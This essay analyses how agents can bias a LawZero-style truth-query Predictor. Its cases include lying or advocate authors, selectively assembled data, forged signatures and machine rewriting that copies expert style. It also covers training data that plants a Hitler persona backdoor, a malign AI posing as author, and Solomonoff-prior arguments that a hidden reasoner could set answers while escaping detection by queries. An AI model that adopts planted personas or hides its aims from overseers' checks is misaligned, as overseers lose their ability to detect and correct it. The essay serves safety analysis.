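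Not every shift caused by an agent is a fault. Imagine a million questions with thirty documents each, half of them with X true, and suppose the weights in the calculation match the real frequencies. Independent people wrote the documents for 990,000 of the questions. X is true in 495,000 of these, and in about 613 of those all thirty authors say so. Liars wrote the documents for the other 10,000 questions. X is false in 5,000 of these, and all thirty documents assert it. The Predictor gets thirty documents for X about 5,613 times, and X is true in 11% of those cases.

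So 0.11 is the right answer, and any other would be worse on average. The shift is *warranted* because the hypothesis about the liar is weighted correctly. An answer of 0.11 would still mislead people in the 613 cases where X is true, but no method could identify those cases from the documents' agreement alone.

The same shift is a *bias* if the weight is wrong. If only one set of documents in 10,000 came from a liar, the right answer for N = 30 would be 0.93, and a Predictor that kept the weight of 0.01 would give an answer that is far too low. Reducing the weight by a factor of 100 only delays the reversal by about 21 documents, so enough agreement will overcome a low prior. But on most questions the Predictor will have limited documents, and its answer will depend heavily on the prior.

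This is a difficulty for LawZero's preference for short descriptions. Suppose describing a single lying author takes 30 more bits than describing independent ones. The liar's weight is then about one in a billion, and it would take 94 agreeing documents to make him more probable than the alternative that X is true. But the length of a description doesn't measure how common such liars are. A good Predictor would have to learn that from cases that measurements or confessions have exposed, much as the Dawid–Skene method learns error rates. Where nobody exposes such cases, it would have only the prior.

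Selected data can cause bias even if all the weights are right. Suppose the thirty authors were independent, but whoever assembled the dataset wanted X to look true and left out every document that denied it. If there were plenty of documents on both sides, the dataset would contain thirty documents for X whether X was true or false, so the right answer would be 0.5. A Predictor that did not allow for such selection would output 0.11 if it allowed for the lying author, and nearly 1 if it did not.

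Bengio and colleagues' formal model has a separate variable for which statement became each observation in the dataset. A hypothesis can therefore include somebody selecting the data, and the posterior can reflect this. But their analysis excludes data that somebody has constructed so that deploying the resulting posterior will have a particular effect. They think such data would be difficult to construct, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to arise by accident.

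That is plausible for an attack meant to control the Predictor's answers across many subjects. It is less reassuring for a single claim, since ten documents in the calculation were enough to make a Predictor almost certain of the claim when its model left out the hidden author. Contextualization wouldn't stop this, because every record would be accurate. People who write to persuade others already produce this kind of data, and they would have more reason to if they knew a widely used Predictor would learn from it.

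## Text whose author has to be inferred

An agent can also affect the answer through a single document. LawZero's records name a source, but a lot of text is unsigned, some carries a false name, and an increasing amount comes from AI systems. The Predictor then has to infer who wrote the text, so the author's identity becomes another latent variable:

P(X | text) = Σ over possible authors of P(author | text) × P(X | author, text).

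A next-token query uses the same first factor, the posterior over who wrote the text. It differs only in the second factor, which is the probability that this author would continue with a given word.

### An expert or an advocate

Suppose an unsigned text asserts X, which has a prior probability of 0.5. The author is either an expert, who is right with probability 0.95, or an advocate, who asserts X regardless. Let p be the probability that the expert wrote the text, before taking into account which side the text is on. The expert asserts X with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, while the advocate asserts it with probability 1 either way. By Bayes' rule,

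P(X | text) = (0.95p + 1 − p) / (0.95p + 1 − p + 0.05p + 1 − p) = (1 − 0.05p) / (2 − p).

This gives

p = 0.95: 0.9525 / 1.05 = 0.91

p = 0.7: 0.965 / 1.3 = 0.74

p = 0.2: 0.99 / 1.8 = 0.55.

The assertion is evidence about who wrote it. The expert asserts X only half the time and the advocate always does, so seeing the assertion halves the odds that the author is the expert. If p, the probability that the author is the expert, starts at 0.7, it falls to 0.54, and the answer is 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.74. A Predictor that kept p at 0.7 would answer 0.815.

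If the text had denied X, only the expert could have written it, and the probability of X would be 0.05. With p at 0.2, the Predictor should give an assertion a probability of 0.9 and a denial 0.1. Its average answer is then 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as the prior. So advocates can raise the average answer only by distorting the Predictor's estimate of how common they are.

One way to mislead the Predictor is to copy the expert's style. Suppose p, the probability that the author is an expert, starts at 0.2, and the Predictor has learned that 84% of experts and 9% of advocates write in a technical style. A technical text then raises p to 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.072) = 0.7, and the answer is 0.74. Suppose the advocates then start using a language model to rewrite their texts, so that 84% of those are technical too. The style no longer distinguishes the two groups, so p should stay at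 0.2 and the right answer is 0.55, but a Predictor trained before the change will still return 0.74.

The Predictor answered a question about the world with only a number, so no character spoke, and it calculated correctly from the percentages it had learned. The advocates still moved the answer by 0.19, because the Predictor was wrong about who was writing. This error would also hurt experts who write plainly, since the Predictor would mistake many of them for advocates.

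### Names that may be false

A forged signature can make the answer worse. Bengio and colleagues define a communication act as naming the agent who made it, so updating on the record makes that name certain too. If an advocate signs the text with the expert's name and the contextualization software enters the expert as the author, p becomes 1 and the answer becomes 0.95. Later evidence of the forgery could not lower the answer.

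A safer record would contain only the software's observation that a certain page showed this text above the expert's name on a certain date. The claim that the expert wrote it would then be a hypothesis like any other. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about language models trained on text with web addresses and dates attached. This metadata is only another observation, which somebody could have faked or mislabelled. The paper recommends that developers commit to using only genuine metadata in training, and make the commitment obvious to the model. Developers can keep that commitment for labels they add themselves, but not for signatures that arrive with the text.

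Even a genuine signature on machine-written text can mislead. A doctor may ask an AI system to write an article and then sign it, or may dictate the argument and let the system choose the words. When judging whether X is true, who decided what to claim usually matters more than who chose the words.

### How much a text reveals

Current language models are surprisingly good at inferring where a text's ideas and prose came from. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a single text, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. On 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97%. Its accuracy on prose was lowest, at 81%, when a model had written or edited a person's ideas, but it was right about the ideas in 99% of those cases.

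The models could often name the person, too. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it gave a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models correctly attributed 42% of short scientific texts, while human researchers correctly attributed 11%.

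These results depend on how much of an author's writing a model has probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writers of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, 20% for moderately familiar authors, and none of the 91 stories by unknown ones. Familiarity matters less for a truth query than for unmasking someone, because the Predictor has to estimate how reliable the author is, and the name is only one way to do that. An unknown author may still write recognisably like a chemist or a salesman, but a style shared by many people is weak evidence of whether a particular chemist is careful.

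Linking an anonymous text to the same person's other texts would help more, because the Predictor could then use that person's record on questions that measurements have settled. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, misidentified 25 and abstained on most of the rest. The researchers note that people who link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide.

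Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model that Desai and colleagues tested exceeded 35% for the other eight developers. The models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude, perhaps because Kimi's developers had trained it on Claude's outputs. If Claude were more accurate than Kimi on some subject, a Predictor that made the same mistake would give Kimi's claims on that subject too much weight.

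Desai and colleagues also looked at misleading dates. Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date earlier than modern language models as a reason that a text must be human. When it did this for texts with human ideas and machine prose, its accuracy on the prose was 35%, compared with 80% for such texts overall. But changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of its verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas, no more than repeating the same question did. The date was therefore probably not what led to the verdict, even when the model gave it as a reason. The Predictor's stated reasons for attributing a text to someone may be unreliable in the same way.

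Authors can also disguise themselves. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that infers who wrote a news article and explains which features of the style point to that person. Zhang and Zhang then used the explanation to guide a rewrite that kept the meaning but made the author harder to identify. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting by AI gave only partial protection. Both groups studied hiding an author's identity, which is easier than passing for a particular expert. But a list of the features that identify an expert could also help an impostor.

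### When the likeliest author is a malign AI

Hubinger and colleagues describe a much more serious case. They treat a language model as a predictor of what its data-collection process would pick up, as one might predict the next image from a camera. The predictor takes a prompt as evidence that a certain text exists, and infers which situations could have produced that text, including who could have written it.

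Some texts are more likely to have been written by an AI than by a human. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a prompt, dated one year ahead, that begins a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. People are unlikely to produce one so soon, but a malign superintelligence might write something that looked like a solution in order to manipulate its readers. If that is the most likely explanation, a good predictor will continue the text as the malign AI would, which can be dangerous even if the predictor itself is neither superintelligent nor malign.

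Let m be the probability that a malign AI exists and produces the text, and h the probability that people produce it. If there are no other possible authors,

P(malign AI | text) = m / (m + h).

If m is 0.001 and h, the probability that people would produce the text, is 0.1, the text has a 1% chance of coming from the malign AI. If h is 0.00001, the chance is 99%. Asking for more impressive work lowers h. A user could add details that make powerful AI less likely, such as a war that destroyed the chip factories, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that this helps only up to a point. A malign AI that already exists could fake the evidence for any of these details, so each improbable detail lowers h further while m stays roughly the same.

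Given the same prior and data, a Predictor answering a truth query should also give the malign AI a probability of 99%. This inference makes a next-token query dangerous, but it makes the answer to a truth query more cautious. Suppose the text proposes a plan and asserts that it is safe, which has a prior probability of 0.5. A human author would be right 95% of the time, while the malign AI would make the assertion whether or not the plan was safe. The answer is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.50, so the text has almost no effect. If the malign AI mostly published unsafe plans, the answer would be lower.

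Hubinger and colleagues also assume that users can condition only on observations, such as a news report that no advanced AI exists, and not on the fact itself. LawZero's factual syntax is supposed to remove this restriction. If statements in that syntax keep their plain meaning, a questioner can condition on there being no malign AI, without interference from faked evidence. But the answer of 0.95 would then apply only to a world without malign AI, so it would be a poor reason to trust the plan in the actual world.

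Hubinger and colleagues observe that their approach works only if things were already going to be safe. Where misaligned AIs are likely, a model that predicts what will be written is likely to predict text by those AIs. Truth queries seem to do better in such a world, because as malign authors become more common, the Predictor should give testimony less weight and rely more on measurements and its prior. This makes it less useful, but the user no longer receives a malign AI's text as the system's own answer. A computer-checked proof would keep its full value, because it enters the data as a fact whatever its author wanted.

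One part of the argument still holds. If someone uses truth queries about the next word to write out the rest of the plan, the result will again be the Predictor's best guess at what the malign AI would write.

### Identities acquired from harmless facts

Experiments show that existing models infer an author from scattered clues, and that this can change how they behave. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and reports training GPT-4.1 on the data again. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the dataset also had 3,000 ordinary examples without that format.

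When later asked to use the same format, the trained models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers. They also gave harmful or hostile answers to 11% of a set of open-ended questions unrelated to his biography. Without the format, they behaved normally. The training data didn't name Hitler or state his political views. The models apparently inferred who would give such answers, and then answered other questions as he might.

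Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a similar effect without any training by putting the facts in the prompt (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). Llama 3.3 70B switched to the Hitler identity at around six facts, and the share of answers it gave as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve as they added more. Updating by Bayes' rule would produce such a curve. If each fact is ten times more likely to come from Hitler than from the usual assistant, and the odds start at a million to one against Hitler, the odds are even after six facts. The probability that the author is Hitler is 1% after four facts and 99% after eight.

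With 32 facts in the prompt, the average score for harmless and helpful answers to 38 broader questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds produced no such change, even with 90 examples. The researchers think the change requires facts from which the model can infer a coherent and familiar person.

A model can identify the person and still not use that conclusion consistently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave between 90 and 102 generic facts about a historical figure to copies of the open model OLMo3-32B saved at different points in its pre-training. The later copies named Hitler about 90% of the time, but their accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one copy to the next.

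### Evidence or a role

LawZero replies that the Predictor treats an inferred author as evidence and does not play a role. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a system trained to explain human behaviour can understand deceptive agents and predict what they will do without imitating them. In the Hitler example, the Predictor should also conclude that the answers fit Hitler, and so give a high probability to the statement that the person answering was born in Austria. This conclusion should affect its view of other claims only to the extent that Hitler's having made them is evidence for or against them.

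The two sums over authors support this reply. In the experiments, the facts appeared as the assistant's own answers, so their author was also the next speaker. A truth query is different because only the text it is given has an author, not the answer.

A small observation supports the same conclusion. A reader who tried to reproduce the result of Berczi and colleagues put 15 of the facts into a single user message. In both replies the reader posted, Llama treated the facts as describing someone else. It wrote in one that a question about gender roles was hard to answer without more context, and in the other it attributed traditional views on the subject to "the individual in question". Berczi and colleagues had seen similar behaviour, and accept that the effect of facts in a prompt is largely role-play by a model that has guessed what the user wants.

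Stronger support comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that the outputs of their truth probes barely changed when models played historical characters. This was true even though the models answered questions about their name, birthplace and era in character 100% of the time after a prompt, and 98% of the time after training on 300 answers. When challenged, the models often withdrew one of the character's false claims while still speaking as the character. The researchers also found a direction in the network that separated falsehoods the character would have believed from other falsehoods, and it was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. So even a chat model can represent what a person believes separately from what is true.

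But this separation can fail. After the more thorough character training, Llama denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Dubiński and colleagues also tested something close to contextualization, by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data to explain the odd answers. Without the instruction at test time, seven of ten models gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the models almost always gave his name, apart from one that the researchers left out because the method had failed on it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the Hitler identity. Training had linked the identity partly to the wording of the explanation, not only to its meaning.

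A more specific explanation worked better. When the instruction asked for answers that a well-known person of the twentieth century might have given, the identity disappeared in every model and returned only with very similar instructions. LawZero's records, which name their sources, are even more specific. But Dubiński and colleagues warn against generalizing from two instructions, and all of these models learned by next-token prediction.

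Marking text by its format can also keep what a model learns from each format too separate. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to adopt the Hitler identity only when a tag was present, and then gave it examples in which the assistant described itself as an AI. Examples with the tag reduced the share of answers in Hitler's name from 60% to zero, while examples without it raised the share to 72%. The model seems to have represented its identity separately for each format, and evidence in one format did not correct the other. For the Predictor, however, what it learns about an author from communication acts has to change its answers in factual syntax.

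One could test this by asking the Predictor for the probability r that the expert wrote the unsigned text and, separately, for the probability of X. The second answer should be 0.95r + 0.5(1 − r). If the Predictor returns 0.54 for the expert and 0.9 for X, its first answer reflects the chance that the author is an advocate, but its second does not. The test would not expose the advocates who copied the technical style, because the Predictor would return 0.54 and 0.74, which are consistent with each other. Finding that error requires texts with known authors, including some who were trying to pass for somebody else.

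## A hypothesis in which an agent sets the answer

The relocation objection has a stronger form, in which a hypothesis uses an agent to decide whether X is true. The liars, advocates and forgers in the earlier examples could change only the evidence. What they wrote did not affect whether the water was safe, and the Predictor could allow for a writer's aims once it had inferred them.

This form comes from an argument about an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Mark Xu developed it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), with examples and replies to objections.

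### Reasoners inside a short program

The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, gives a probability to every string of symbols. To find a string's probability, add up the weights of all the computer programs that run without input and print that string, where a program of L bits has weight 2^−L. Someone who has seen 0101 can predict the next symbol by comparing the totals for 01010 and 01011. Long programs get little weight, but a program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

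Xu asks which short programs would predict what a certain person types next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universe has simpler starting conditions than the room, but the program then needs instructions for finding the person and picking out the typing, which are probably very complicated. A stranger program would simulate another universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and copy the typing from their simulation.

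Programs that use this roundabout method can still be short. In Xu's invented programming language python^10, every letter of an instruction must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to put ordinary Python in quotation marks, where letters need no repetition, and run it with the command "exec". If python^10 had some safety property that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

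The argument holds that the other universe could contain intelligent life, since very simple laws may be enough to produce it. Its inhabitants could work out that their universe is simple. They would then know that programs simulating it have a lot of weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere might base decisions on that prior. So they could choose a part of their universe that a short program is likely to read, and use it to display accurate predictions of someone else's world. The program that simulates them would keep its weight as long as the predictions stayed accurate. When an important decision came up, they could display whatever answer suited them.

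Xu estimates that such a program might take perhaps 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, take about 4 bytes. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and instructions for reading the output 2. By comparison, the observations that single out an important decision made with this prior might contain a million bytes, which leaves plenty of room to specify a universe whose inhabitants care about that decision.

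The inhabitants can also concentrate their efforts on a small share of universes and decisions. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, they could gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or roughly 30 to 40 bits. Nobody has a good way to check these figures.

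### Two places for an agent in a hypothesis

In the formal model of Bengio and colleagues, each of the Predictor's hypotheses is a causal model that gives every variable an equation, which determines its value from its causes and random noise. There are far too many variables to list the equations, so each hypothesis is a program that takes a variable and returns its equation. The prior must give every such program a probability above zero.

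In one kind of hypothesis that contains an agent, the agent acts in the world. For example, the owner of the well put up the notice to sell water. The equation for the notice includes the owner's aims, while the equation for the water's safety includes things such as the rock and the bacteria. Different aims might change the notice, but they would not change the water.

In the other kind of hypothesis, the program runs a simulated agent when it reaches X and makes X true or false according to what the agent chooses. If such a program were correct, the world would be something like a simulation whose operators decide what is true, and the agent's choice would be the right answer. The danger is that the program might be wrong and still have a large weight in the posterior.

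The two kinds usually move the answer in opposite directions. A liar who wants people to believe X lowers the Predictor's probability for X once the Predictor gives weight to the possibility of a lie. A reasoner who wants people to believe that X is false can make X false in the hypothesis, which moves the Predictor's answer towards 0, as intended. If that hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the reasoner determines the answer rather than just influencing it, and the Predictor returns the reasoner's opinion even though the query was about the world.

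### A lie that nobody scores

Next-token prediction offers some protection against such a reasoner, because each prediction is eventually checked against the actual token. Suppose a hypothesis containing a reasoner has odds of 32 to 1 over an honest one, which gives it a weight of 0.97. If the honest hypothesis gives the actual token a probability of 0.7 and the reasoner gives it 0.01, the odds fall by a factor of 70 and the weight drops to 0.31. A reasoner can therefore tell very few large lies before losing most of its weight, although one may be enough if somebody acts on the forecast before the token arrives.

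A latent truth variable may never be observed. Let X now be the statement "The owner believed the water was safe when the notice went up". Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so we can generally only infer their probability. If two hypotheses disagree about X but give every record the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged, so the hypothesis that is wrong about X isn't penalized for it.

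More data of the same kind would not help. Bengio and colleagues require only that the data eventually reveal everything about the causal model that can be learned from observable variables. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more generally that data alone cannot settle which causal model is correct. Bengio and colleagues accept a mild version of this. In their framework, no data can distinguish a model that derives an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms from one that does the reverse. That ambiguity is harmless because both models give the same answers about everything, whereas the honest hypothesis and the one with the reasoner give different answers about the owner.

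A fact with observable consequences is harder to lie about. Suppose unsafe water makes each drinker ill with probability 0.5, and ten drinkers stay well. A hypothesis in which the water is unsafe and this link to illness holds makes that outcome about a thousand times less likely than one in which the water is safe, a loss of ten bits. An exception for these drinkers would avoid the loss but make the program longer. Semantic anchoring relies on the same kind of penalty, which is smaller for the owner's belief because it has fewer recorded consequences. The penalty may also be smaller for a reasoner who chooses every value case by case, since the program then needs no written exceptions, but that reasoner has to get all the observed cases right.

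### Counting the bits

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, gives 2^−L as an example of a prior for hypotheses of length L, the same weighting as the universal prior. Suppose an honest hypothesis gives X a probability of 0.30. A rival needs k more bits to describe, fits the data b bits better (it makes them 2^b times as likely), and gives X a probability of 0. Then

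odds of the rival = 2^−k × 2^b = 2^(b−k)

P(X | data) = 0.30 / (1 + 2^(b−k)).

With k = 20, the results are as follows.

| Better fit, b | Odds of the rival | Weight of the rival | Answer for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.000001 | 0.30 |
| 15 bits | 1 to 32 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 20 bits | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 25 bits | 32 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.009 |
| 30 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.0003 |

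A rival hypothesis has almost no effect if it fits no better than the honest one, but it determines the answer if it fits 25 bits better. The objection therefore depends on whether the rival's advantage in fit, b, can exceed its extra length, k.

The simplest rival copies the honest hypothesis and adds an instruction to let a reasoner choose X. It makes the same predictions about every record, so b is exactly 0, and the added instruction makes it k bits longer. The records therefore can't raise or lower its weight relative to the honest hypothesis. Even a thousand such rivals with k = 20 would have a total weight of only about 0.001, though that weight will never quite disappear.

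A rival that doesn't copy the honest hypothesis could fit the data better by luck, but probability theory limits how often this happens. Suppose the honest hypothesis is correct, meaning that its probabilities match those of the world. Then the ratio of the probability any given rival assigns to the data to the probability the honest hypothesis assigns is at most 1 on average. The chance that this ratio reaches 2^b is therefore at most 2^−b, which for 25 bits is about one in 33 million. This is a strong argument for LawZero, and it applies however clever the reasoners are.

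But the argument needs a correct hypothesis that is at most moderately longer than its rivals. Requirement 3.11 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues is that the range of hypotheses must include a correct one. They support this by noting that hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, so every known scientific model should be expressible. However, this doesn't limit how long the correct hypothesis can be. If it takes 100 bits more than the rival, k is −100, and a rival that matches its predictions starts with odds of 2^100 to 1 in its favor.

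The Predictor also has to find a good hypothesis within its computing budget. If it never considers the correct one, the rival competes only against the best honest hypothesis the Predictor has found, and the one-in-33-million limit does not apply. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, makes a related criticism of Bengio and colleagues' earlier bound on harm. That bound assumes an adequate model of the world, and the post argues that nobody could enforce this condition without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

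### Where a rival could save bits

In the universal-prior argument, a hypothesis in which an agent sets the answer can be shorter partly because it needs fewer bits to locate the data. An honest program has to simulate a universe and then locate one person's typing in it. Reasoners in a simulated universe may shorten the second step by deliberately displaying the typing somewhere easy to find. LawZero's records should reduce this advantage. The variable's name for a thermometer reading, for example, includes the place and date, so no hypothesis needs extra bits to find them.

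The 30 to 40 bits from concentrating on important decisions may not apply here either. Reasoners gain them by betting that the data will reach somebody who uses a favourable prior to make an important decision, and an honest program that just simulates physics includes no such bet. In LawZero's formal model, the causal equations don't determine which statements enter the dataset, so it is unclear whether a rival hypothesis could gain any bits by explaining why these particular records reached the Predictor.

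But when statements are the variables, a hypothesis in which an agent sets the answer could be shorter for another reason. Every hypothesis has to supply an equation for "The owner believed the water was safe" and for every other admissible sentence. A program that starts from the laws of physics would have to translate English into arrangements of matter, and the code for that could easily take more bits than the laws. A program that simulates someone who understands English already contains a translator, much as "exec" gives python^10 access to a shorter language.

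The simulated translator might be honest, and then its answers would be fine. But the prior depends only on the length of the program. If an honest translator and a scheming one take the same number of bits to specify and agree on every observed record, they will have equal weight in the posterior. Nobody has measured the length of any of these programs, so this argument shows how b could exceed k, but not that it probably does.

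### Doubts about the original argument

Xu considers the objection that a program which predicts well and then starts to lie must be longer than one which just predicts well. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the inhabitants work out the strategy of lying for themselves. This reply seems right for a whole simulated universe, but the objection still applies to a rival that copies an honest hypothesis and adds an instruction, because the instruction makes the program longer.

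Another objection is that reasoners in different universes would have different aims, so their efforts would cancel out. Xu answers that a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description, so one simple universe may dominate any particular decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal weight, each could act on 1% of occasions and expect a hundredth of the gains.

For truth queries, cancellation is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose one rival makes X false and another makes it true, and each has odds of 32 to 1 over the honest hypothesis. The answer is

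(0.30 + 32 × 0 + 32 × 1) / (1 + 32 + 32) = 0.50.

Neither reasoner gets the answer it wanted, but the Predictor has still lost nearly all the evidence that made 0.30 the honest answer.

The computing power required is a more serious problem for the argument. The reasoners would have to simulate other universes in enough detail to know how people there will use the prior, and they could use that computing power for things they value more. Xu thinks the simulations might be worthwhile because the computing power needed is fairly fixed and there are many universes to influence, but concedes that the reasoners would need more if the outcome depended on precise historical details.

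An actual Predictor can't run a program that simulates a universe for billions of years, so a reasoner that affects its answers must fit inside the Predictor's own computation and still predict the records at least as well as the honest hypotheses do. This could happen, since some methods of solving a problem are vastly more efficient than others, but it is much harder than having a short description.

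A later post, Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), moves the argument closer to real systems. Wyeth points out that the universal prior does not predict that it is running on a computer, even though anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of that universe. Wyeth thinks this mistake makes the argument somewhat credible, but still has many doubts about whether it works.

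LawZero's formal model partly corrects the mistake. It includes the Predictor's released answers as variables in the world and excludes hypotheses in which those answers cause the training records. It still allows hypotheses in which a simulated reasoner forecasts how people will use an answer, because that forecast is not an effect of the answer itself.

David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument does not depend on the universal prior. The simpler version applies to any question-answering AI that gives significant probability to being in a simulation, because whoever runs the simulation could then manipulate its answers. This version is more relevant to LawZero because the Predictor cannot run another universe, but it could assign some probability to the statement that the operators of a simulation decide what is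 true, as it can to any statement. It would then have to estimate what those operators want, with little evidence to go on.

### Whether a neutral prior keeps such agents out

Bengio and colleagues reply that the prior, which favors short descriptions, is meant to be neutral. Updating then reweights each hypothesis by how well it explains a fixed dataset, regardless of whether the resulting Predictor would cause a desired or harmful outcome. They also suggest that mechanisms able to support a difficult harmful plan should occupy only a small part of the space of models, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination.

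Neutrality in this sense works well against agents who act in the world. The owner's wish to sell water adds weight to the hypothesis about the owner only to the extent that the hypothesis explains the notice.

Neutrality gives much less protection against a reasoner who assigns truth values. The update doesn't depend on what the Predictor's answer will cause, but a reasoner inside one of the hypotheses can take those effects into account. With k = 20 and b = 25, Bayes' rule would give the hypothesis containing the reasoner a weight of 0.97, even though it compares the lengths and fits of all the hypotheses impartially.

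The point about coordination is also weaker than it looks, because the number of mechanisms doesn't determine their total weight when the prior favours short descriptions. One program of 100 bits has as much weight as 2^900 programs of 1,000 bits each. The rarity of coordinated plans among all programs therefore gives little reassurance if a few short programs produce planners when they run. Bengio has also argued that predictors with aims of their own occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of possible predictors. That argument is about which networks training might produce, and doesn't bear on which hypotheses have weight in the posterior that the network is supposed to match.

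There is also no single neutral measure of length. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains that the universal prior depends on the choice of a universal machine, which is in effect a programming language. The standard reply is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. The universal prior is also impossible to compute, and the standard reply to that problem is to use a computable approximation. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

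Convergence would not settle the question about the owner. Predictors with different priors may come to agree about future records and still disagree about a variable that no record reveals. If one language describes the reasoner in 20 fewer bits than another, that difference may persist no matter how much data arrives.

In natural language, a hypothesis can introduce an agent with one short sentence, such as "A hidden agent decides every fact nobody measures." At roughly one bit per character, that sentence would take about 50 bits, so adding it to an honest hypothesis would make the result about 10^15 times less probable than the honest hypothesis alone. The sentence also leaves out what the agent wants, so it would need more bits before it implied anything about the owner. A short sentence becomes dangerous only if it also replaces something long in the honest hypothesis or improves the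 fit.

Bengio and colleagues prove a more precise kind of neutrality, which they call *consequence-invariance*. Possible futures can be relabelled without changing the past or any prior probability, for instance by swapping heads and tails for all future fair coins. If the query is relabelled to match, the posterior gives the same answer as before, so it cannot favour one of two futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues add that this ensures neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. A hypothesis in which a reasoner wants X to be false and one in which it wants X to be true are interchangeable only if they have equal prior weight, so the symmetry fails if one is five bits shorter.

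They also require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, which reflects the assumption that the laws of nature don't change. This rules out a crude rival hypothesis in which ordinary physics applies until the Predictor is released and a reasoner then takes over, but not one in which the same reasoner has chosen all the values from the start and has so far chosen accurately wherever anyone could check.

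### Containing an agent without being one

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about malicious agents. They argue that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents "without being one" because it has no objective concerning its own released answers. They add that modelling such an agent should make the system more cautious about harm.

Asking whether X is true, rather than what an agent would say about X, works as intended for agents in the world. The posterior gave weight to a liar being behind the thirty documents, yet its answer moved away from the one the liar wanted.

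A posterior dominated by the rival with k = 20 and b = 25 also has no objective, keeps no secrets and isn't an agent. But its answer about the owner's belief is 0.009, because a reasoner in one of its hypotheses chose the value 0. The appendix answers whether the posterior is an agent, which is a separate question from whether its answer follows an agent's aims.

Training would make the Predictor reproduce this answer. In the earlier formula for the slope, take the honest answer as q = 0.30 and the posterior as p = 0.009. The slope is

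ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.009 / 0.991) ≈ 3.9,

which is positive, so training lowers the answer until it reaches 0.009. A Predictor that kept returning 0.30 would be making an error by the standard of its own objective.

LawZero's wider safety argument puts a bound on how likely training is to produce a Predictor that departs from the posterior in a coordinated and harmful way. Bengio and colleagues say that a malicious process hidden in the network's weights would be such a departure, and that training would penalise it. The argument doesn't cover a reasoner in the posterior itself, because that involves no departure. Bengio and colleagues also say that their theorems don't cover whether the posterior is adequate, or the possibility that somebody might engineer the prior or the data. A reasoner in the posterior leads to much the same result as such engineering, even though nobody has engineered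 anything.

### Whether the agent would show

The appendix also argues that if a malicious agent came to dominate the explanations of the data, people could detect it by querying those explanations. This is plausible for an agent in the world. In the example with thirty documents, the hidden author had a posterior probability of 0.89. A truth query about whether one person wrote them all should return that number, provided someone thinks to ask it or the Explainer proposes the idea.

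A reasoner that assigns truth values is harder to detect, because "An agent decides whether X is true" is also a statement with a truth variable, which the reasoner can set to false. The honest hypothesis also gives this statement a probability near 0, so a query about it would return an answer near 0 even though the hypothesis with the reasoner has a weight of 0.97. Bengio and colleagues' formal model does not build in logical constraints between statements, so it does not automatically prevent this contradiction.

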